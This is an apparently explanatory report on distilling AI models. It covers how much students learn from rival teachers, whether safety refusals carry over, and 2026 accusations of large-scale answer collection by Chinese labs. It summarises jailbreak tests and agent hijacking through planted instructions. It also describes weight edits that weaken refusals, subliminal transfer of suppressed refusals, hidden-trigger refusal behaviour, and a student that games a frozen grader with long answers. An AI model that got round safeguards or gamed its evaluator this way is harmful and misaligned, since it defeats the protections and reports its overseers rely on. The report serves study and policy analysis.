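The choice of questions seemed to matter. A student trained on 1,000 questions picked at random solved 11 of 30 problems, and one trained on questions spread evenly across subjects solved 8, no more than before training. A student trained on all 59,000 examples solved 16. With only 30 problems, some of these differences are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the full data set's result relative to that of the selected 1,000 ran from 13 percentage points worse to 20 better.

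Only 53.6% of the teacher's 1,000 solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. They suspect that the student had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples merely activated this ability. This would explain how 1,000 examples had such a large effect, and it fits the 2023 view of fine-tuning. A student can only draw on abilities it gained in pretraining, and by 2025 open models were gaining much more from it.

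Reasoning may also be easy to activate in recent base models because they have already absorbed reasoning traces from the web. To test this, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement-learning experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so reinforcement learning could develop some reasoning without that exposure. Nobody has run the matching test for s1, which would train a 32-billion-parameter base model known to be free of such text on 1,000 traces.

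s1 also became known for finding that accuracy rises as the model reasons for longer, but this is not evidence about distillation. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that had not learned from a teacher, and traced it mainly to the low end of the scale, where reasoning was cut short. This criticism does not affect the difference between the student's scores before and after training.

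### Choosing the questions and the teacher

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which parts of the procedure matter. They changed one decision at a time, and in each experiment they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on mathematics, programming and science.

The source of the questions had a large effect on how much the student learned. Among sources of programming questions, the best produced a student that averaged 38.8% across all the tests, while the worst produced one that averaged 21.6%. A mix of the two best sources worked better than a mix of sixteen. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions, and removing answers that seemed wrong gave no clear benefit. A distiller can therefore reuse good questions and skip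 most of the checking.

They then compared three teacher models. R1 outscored Alibaba's QwQ-32B on many of the tests, by 23 percentage points on one set of engineering-entrance problems, but QwQ-32B was the better teacher. Students that learned mathematics from QwQ-32B averaged 71.6% on the mathematics tests, against 64.8% for students of R1. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, was by far the worst teacher of the three, so a smaller teacher is not always better.

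For the final model, Guha and colleagues collected 1.2 million worked solutions from QwQ-32B. After training on these, their student's average over 12 tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%, and its score on the 2025 AIME, which the team had kept out of the earlier experiments, rose from 8.0% to 53.3%. But its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

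Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the effect of the teacher more systematically. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text, using up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss, which is its average penalty when predicting text it has not seen. For ordinary training without a teacher, they express the loss as

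L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the remaining letters stand for constants that the researchers fit to their results. Adding parameters or tokens reduces the part in brackets, with diminishing returns.

Busbridge and colleagues' law for distillation predicts the student's loss from the student's size, the number of tokens it learns from, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data matter only through the teacher's loss. Improving the teacher improves the student up to a point, and then makes it worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in how much the two models can learn. The student's predictions also moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved.

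This may partly explain why QwQ-32B taught better than R1, but the two teachers also write out their reasoning differently, and the reasoning experiments did not separate these causes. The scaling law also comes from students trained from scratch on the teacher's token probabilities, which is quite different from a company fine-tuning a finished model on text.

The paper's economic conclusion applies more directly. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training produces a model at least as good as distillation does. Below a certain amount of training, which increases with the student's size, distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or has other uses. An imitator always meets this condition because another company has already built the teacher. A company that would train a teacher only to produce one student would do better to train the student directly.

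### Imitating a closed chat model

The best teachers in these experiments were open models, or a closed one that showed its reasoning. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder case of a teacher that returns only ordinary replies. The researchers sent about 200,000 prompts from chatbot users to OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained five Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the answers.

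Plain fine-tuning, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the standard baseline when only text is available, has a known weakness. The student practises on the teacher's writing but must later continue from its own, including its own mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore added a second model, called a discriminator, which gives each answer a score D. The discriminator's training reduces the penalty

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

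where σ turns the difference into a probability. If the discriminator scores the teacher's answer two points higher, σ is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the two equally, the penalty is 0.69, so training pushes it to tell them apart. The student, meanwhile, makes eight attempts at each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts that score highest. The two models train together, each adapting to the other. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead, the student soon learned to exploit it by writing excessively long answers.

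The teacher answers each prompt only once. As *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out, this method can reuse the stored answers throughout training, while other methods ask the teacher to grade every new attempt by the student, which is expensive. A competitor could therefore keep improving its student long after it stopped querying the teacher.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the largest student, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 52.1, slightly above the 51.7 of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But the same student had scored 50.0 before any training, and even the 3-billion-parameter Qwen started at 45.8. A measure that puts the unmodified student within two points of GPT-5-Chat can't detect most of what makes the larger model better, so the final score doesn't show that the student caught up with its teacher.

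The student's answers also grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. Automatic judges often score longer answers higher, so length may account for some of the gain. The human evaluation is more reassuring because people preferred the new student to both its untrained and fine-tuned versions in most comparisons, but it did not include the teacher. The experiment covered only general chat, not mathematics or programming. It therefore shows that users may like the imitation better than the original student, but does not settle the question from 2023 of whether the imitation is also correct more often.

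Students trained by plain fine-tuning repeated more of GPT-5-Chat's exact phrases than those trained with the discriminator, yet scored lower. How closely a student copies its teacher's wording is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned.

### Coding agents and long tasks

Much of the commercial value of current models comes from their work as agents, which run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Fewer researchers have studied how well students can imitate this work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough studies and reports more than 100 controlled experiments. Each training example was a complete record of an agent attempting a task on a computer, including its commands and their output.

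The largest model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 100,000 such records produced by GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real faults in software projects, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of command-line tasks.

The researchers had set aside five further tests while they developed the method. Scores rose on all five, including from 9.3% to 44.0% on financial research and from 6.8% to 47.8% on medical-record tasks, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on editing code in several languages. Broad imitation worked much better here than Gudibande and colleagues had found. Part of the gain may be basic competence with the software that connects a model to a computer, since the untrained students often performed poorly in it. That competence is useful, but it is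 easier to learn than judgment about how to approach a difficult task.

In a comparison of five teachers, each supplying 10,000 records to train an 8-billion-parameter student, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model on the tests but the worst teacher. Its student scored 21.7% on a sample of SWE-bench problems, against 28.0% for the student of GLM-4.7 and 33.3% for that of Kimi K2.5, another open Chinese model. The capacity gap may be the cause, or the records may have contained less to learn from because OpenAI hides or summarises its models' reasoning. In the second case, the result would reflect what OpenAI withholds more than how well its model could teach.

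Task variety also mattered more than it had in mathematics. Once the data set reached about 31,600 records, having the teacher attempt the same tasks again brought no clear improvement. Rewriting 997 of the tasks into more than 21,000 variations did bring a clear improvement, even though the underlying problems were the same.

Imitation turned out to be most valuable as preparation for reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B, with the following average scores on three tests:

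| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.6% |
| Imitation alone | 15.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 21.7% |

The untrained model succeeded so rarely that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. After the model was trained to copy a teacher, some of its own attempts worked, and it could then improve through reinforcement learning. A competitor might likewise use a rival's answers only for this early stage and do the rest of the training itself.

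These experiments provide little evidence about very long tasks. In the comparisons of training methods, each example had to fit within 32,768 tokens, which is too short for a software project that continues for days. The researchers also tested reinforcement learning only on the 8-billion-parameter model, and every student came from the Qwen3 family.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The table below compares students with their teachers on tests that both took. The last column gives the share of the original gap between their scores that the student closed. The row for DeepSeek's student is approximate because its starting score is the one Muennighoff and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

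| Experiment | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues: public conversations | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | None |
| Gudibande and colleagues: 6,000 trivia questions | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues: 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| *DeepSeek-R1*: 800,000 samples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
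| Ye and colleagues: plain fine-tuning | Chat, judged by GPT-4o | 50.0 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 35% |
| Ye and colleagues: with discriminator | Chat, judged by GPT-4o | 50.0 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 124% |

The student outperforms its teacher only in the last row, which has the least informative test. On questions with checkable answers, good students scored close to their teachers but below them. Busbridge and colleagues observed students with a lower loss than their teachers, so copying does not strictly limit a student to its teacher's level, but these were small models learning to predict web text.

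A student could more plausibly surpass its teacher if imitation were followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. In the agent experiments, this improved the student considerably beyond what it had learned by copying, but the final student wasn't compared with its teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

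It is also unclear how these results apply to students as large as frontier models. The largest student in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as R1. A frontier developer's own model would start with far more knowledge, which should help it learn from a teacher's examples. In the agent experiments, for example, training on 100,000 records raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average by 22 percentage points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 17. But a model already nearly as good as its teacher has less to gain, and gaining a few more points on a difficult test might take far more data than gaining the first twenty did.

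The strongest evidence of large gains is for skills with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, when the student is already capable and its training data shows how the teacher reached its answers. These are among the skills on which frontier developers compete most directly. No public experiment has trained a frontier-size student on a rival's answers and measured the effect, and the companies best able to run one have little reason to publish the results.

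## Whether safeguards and other traits carry over

A student model that learns to program from Claude's answers may not learn to refuse the requests that Claude refuses. In February 2026, Anthropic made this its main safety argument against unauthorised distillation, writing that the resulting models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks. It gave no test results. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told federal agencies that distillation campaigns can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Kratsios was referring to guardrails meant to keep a model's output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", rather than the safeguards Anthropic described.

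### How a copy could lose its safeguards

Commercial models have safeguards at two levels. Model-level safeguards are in the model's weights, because the developer trains it to decline certain requests. System-level safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and block some of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models, makes this distinction in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) when describing its tests.

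A competitor that saves a model's answers does not obtain the classifiers, which run on the provider's servers and leave no trace in ordinary answers. The model's tendency to refuse could show up in the answers, but only if the competitor asks questions that trigger it, and questions about programming or mathematics seldom do. Refusals also teach no skill and might make the competitor's own model decline harmless work, so the competitor has a reason to delete any it collects and train only on the thousands of examples in which the original model helped.

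A student model doesn't automatically get the teacher's safeguards, but its developer can still do safety training, and can deliberately collect the teacher's refusals for that purpose. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes several methods of restoring safeguards to reasoning models. DirectRefusal trains the model on short, templated refusals, which works but can considerably weaken its reasoning. SafeChain adds safeguards through distillation, by training the student on a stronger model's written reasoning about safety.

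In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 on data from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved its safety by 25.3% but made its reasoning worse. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost all requests, including harmless ones, but the student learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals.

Anthropic's complaint alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If this is right, DeepSeek used Claude to help build restrictions different from Anthropic's.

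### Training on harmless answers

One experiment comes close to the situation Anthropic describes. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the fine-tuned model, Meditron and the original LLaMA. A classifier rated 86% of the fine-tuned model's replies unsafe, compared with 66% of Meditron's and 46% of the original LLaMA's. On 5,000 automatically generated requests, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48% respectively.

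Jahan and Sun conclude that the student acquired the teacher's medical skill but not its safety. However, the teacher, Meditron, gives unsafe replies two-thirds of the time, so it has little safety to pass on. The evidence that the student copied Meditron's skill is also weak. On one standard measure of similarity, the student's answers to harmless questions were less similar to Meditron's (0.42) than the original LLaMA's were (0.50). The student may have lost some of its own caution during fine-tuning, which can happen regardless of who wrote the training data. Jahan and Sun did not train a comparison model on medical answers from another source.

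Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, using three pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each student had 2 to 3 billion parameters and, like its larger teacher, had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained one version of each student only on the reference answers to about 15,000 harmless instructions. Another version also learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the test where its distilled version deteriorated most.

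| Student and test | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning weakened safeguards about as much as distillation did. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training on data without refusals, although the teacher may have added to it for Llama. The format of the data also mattered. The figures in the table come from training in chat format, where special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. When trained without the markers, the distilled Gemma student complied with only 19.2% of harmful requests, but it also improved much less at following ordinary instructions.

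Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken a model's safeguards much. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, fine-tuned Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 on harmless answers written by unmodified copies of the same models. The Llama-2 student complied with 2% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for its teacher, and the Qwen2.5 student complied with 6%, compared with 4%. A model has little to change when it trains on output like its own, but it would have to change more to imitate a rival.

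Safeguards also involve several behaviours, which may not all change together. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models produced toxic text for 20.3% of ordinary prompts, compared with 17.7% for conventional instruction-tuned models, and showed stereotyped bias about twice as often. But in one privacy attack, the distilled models leaked information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the conventional models.

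### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can sometimes acquire a trait from data that contains no visible trace of it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask it what its favourite animal is. The student sometimes names cats.

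Cloud and colleagues observed this in several OpenAI models and, for four animals, in Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen and found the effect for more animals. In their best result with the model's usual instructions, training on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same network. Suppose both begin with parameters θ, and training the teacher to love cats moves it to θ + Δ. This also slightly changes which numbers it writes. If J records how the model's output on the number lists responds to each parameter, the change in output is roughly JΔ. In a simplified version with a squared-error penalty, one small training step moves the student by

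η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The component of this movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So learning to write the teacher's numbers moves the student toward the teacher's parameters, and toward its love of cats. A student with different parameters can learn the same numbers through quite different changes, and nothing in the calculation connects those changes to cats.

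König and colleagues showed that weakened refusals can spread the same way. They suppressed the teacher's refusals by altering its internal calculations, then had it answer only harmless questions. With the strongest suppression, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for the control student. The student therefore inherited (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or about 61%, of the teacher's increase in compliance. For Llama-2 the figure was 32%, and the student changed very little until the teacher had almost completely stopped refusing. Each teacher and its student were copies of the same model.

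A rival company usually starts from a different model than the one it imitates. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen on number lists from the open model OLMo, and OLMo on lists from Qwen. No preference transferred in either direction. For example, after training on lists from an OLMo that preferred tigers, Qwen chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for a skill. Its teacher was a Qwen model that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions made another copy of Qwen better at counting, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

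The barrier isn't absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with number lists and small models, many with only 160 million parameters. They counted the runs in which the student's preference rose above that of every control student. The table gives some of their results for Pythia models, with the median increase calculated only from the runs they counted.

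| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually rare and small. Tang and colleagues also mention two studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through ordinary prose. This matters because competitors collect prose, which can convey far more than lists of numbers.

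Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it appeared when they trained a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the introductory instructions it had seen in training did so only 12.9% of the time without them. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained a whole model, so the adapter can't be the complete explanation.

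This evidence suggests that when companies use different base models, a student is unlikely to pick up much of Claude's caution, or hidden flaws, from answers about programming. A developer that wants its model to refuse something will probably have to include examples of refusals or train for it in some other way. Hidden transfer is more likely where companies build on the same open model, such as Qwen, and train on one another's outputs.

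The type of data also affects what a student inherits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the request. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on token probabilities could inherit much more. Ordinary refusals also depend on the request, so a competitor's model trained only on text may not inherit them, for similar reasons.

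### Evaluations of released models

Government tests have found weaker safeguards in several Chinese models than in American ones. In 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals). The models gave detailed help with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models were also far more vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which instructions planted in an email or document redirect an agent to an attacker's task. The US models tested included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so filters on a company's servers probably don't explain the whole difference.

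CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. This looks more like safety training that was uneven across types of request than like a loss of safeguards.

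CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its hosted service, while it tested the US models with their filters on. This was a fair test of what the public can obtain, but it compared GLM-5.2 alone with the US models and their filters combined.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did no better at declining to help with hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distillation, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI did the same in September. But the testers had turned off the US models' filters to measure their full hacking ability, so the evaluation did not compare safeguards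 as customers encounter them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 scores poorly on cyber tasks relative to its general ability. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a data set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. If this explanation is right, the classifiers limited what Kimi K3 could learn from Claude, even though Kimi K3 did not inherit them. Moonshot may also just have put less effort into training the model for cyber tasks.

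Anthropic issued a stronger warning about GLM-5.3 in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals and found that it could still do most of its normal tasks.

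Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison as well as a safety concern. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai also argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive tools. But Z.ai's screening systems can't protect a copy that someone else downloads and runs, whether or not the model learned from a rival.

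GLM-5.3 could have learned to hack without a rival's answers. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's February complaint about distillation named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Z.ai.

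None of these evaluations isolates distillation as the cause of weak safeguards. A released model reflects its base model, all its training data, its developer's safety work and the decision to publish its weights. A company that did little safety training could get the same results without using a rival's answers. To measure the effect of distillation, researchers would need to train two copies of one base model, one on the rival's answers and the other on equally good answers from elsewhere, and then give both the same safety training. Budathoki and colleagues' comparison approximates this on a small scale, but it left out the final round of safety training, when a commercial developer could repair the damage.

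## What developers and US agencies report from traffic records

Examining a finished model rarely shows whose answers its developer trained it on. The provider that sold the answers can find out more easily, because it has records of each request's text, account, payment method, network address and time. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all published findings from such records in 2026, and in September three US agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies. The evidence that some of these companies collected answers on a large scale is fairly strong, but there is much less public evidence about what they did with them.

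### The first counts

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on 12 February that it had found more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out the reasoning that Google normally summarises. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks in languages other than English, so Google inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in those languages. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

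Google did not name the sender. It attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It also said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Some later accounts omit this. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, for example, lists Google among the developers that accused Chinese companies in February.

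Anthropic published its first count on 23 February. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, sent through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. Anthropic does not define an exchange, but it is presumably one request and its reply.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Stated basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against criteria, rewriting politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
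| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and coordination | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for about 1%.

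Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies bought access from resellers, which spread requests across many accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models, although Anthropic presents the switch as showing how a distillation campaign works. The match between the traffic and MiniMax's product plans is more informative, since an ordinary customer would have no reason to follow those plans.

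Anthropic competes with all three companies. It also supports US limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in its post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits. Anthropic chose what to count and when to publish it, though these interests do not make the counts wrong.

### Alibaba and the larger counts of the summer

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter to US Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, dated 10 June. According to TweakTown, the company alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day.

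On 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven companies and gave totals for five of them. The table adds daily averages, because the totals cover periods of very different lengths.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
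| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is nearly 400 times Xiaomi's, but its daily average is about 80 times as high. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day during the two weeks that Anthropic counted.

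The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Subtracting the June figure from the September one leaves at least 122 million exchanges that the letter did not include. If they all came after 5 June, Alibaba's traffic rose to about 2.2 million exchanges a day, which is plausible because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million. Some of them may instead be earlier exchanges that Anthropic had initially missed.

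DeepSeek's count has the same ambiguity. It rose 80-fold, from 150,000 in February to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. DeepSeek may have collected far more than before, but Anthropic had also improved its detection in the meantime, and the later figure appears to include a kind of traffic that the February post does not describe.

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as its own. Anthropic says Moonshot did the same with requests meant for Kimi, relaying almost 300,000 in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts. It also says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training, so the number of exchanges is not a count of training examples.

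The allegation would be serious even if nobody had trained on the answers, because, according to Anthropic, the relayed requests contained sensitive data from people who probably didn't know Claude was processing it. The data included live credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi allegedly sent its customers' saved sessions to Claude as well, but only to collect answers for training.

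Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and says the company used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' answers, filter training data and write practice tasks. Much of this would have helped Zhipu train a model, but counting every exchange as a collected answer would overstate how much new material Zhipu obtained.

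Zhipu says it developed GLM-5.3's hacking ability by letting the model practise in controlled environments. Anthropic's report also alleges that before the release, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges, collected solutions from another US developer's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Claude Fable but gave up because of its cyber safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since a company can train a model on a rival's solutions and then let it practise. Anthropic's traffic records do not show how much each method contributed.

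The September report gives no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran its own resale service through a shell company. A developer that buys transcripts doesn't need to send Claude any questions itself, so a count of its own traffic would miss this material.

### OpenAI's accusations

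In a February 2026 submission to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from US models for distillation and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to passages quoted by Just Security. The allegation supports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek collected answers systematically, but the quoted passages do not include the number collected.

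In July, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused Moonshot of using data from Claude to improve Kimi K3, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in the same month Moonshot denied having created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge if Moonshot had used his company's models in this way.

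In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI described an effort to extract "protected reasoning", its name for the record of a model's working that the company withholds from customers. OpenAI said the people behind the effort had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

Tom's Hardware, citing OpenAI's post, reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, with more than 4,000 users sending 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI had stopped it completely by 28 July. It said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but that it could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group.

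The post does not say how many of the 4,000 users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for blaming people associated with Moonshot. The surge came late in the month when Kimi K3 was already the subject of a public dispute, so it probably did not contribute much to that model.

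OpenAI counted 16,000 requests, about a ten-thousandth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. This does not show that OpenAI had less of a problem, because OpenAI counted requests that fitted one pattern of extraction, while Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to a company's campaign.

An attempt to recover hidden reasoning is suspicious, but it can come from a security researcher as well as a competitor. Tom's Hardware describes a paper dated 10 August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, for which researchers tested similar weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported them to the companies.

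### The advisory of 8 September

The US government had made general accusations since April, when a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published much more specific allegations. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

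| Accused company | Period | US models named | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
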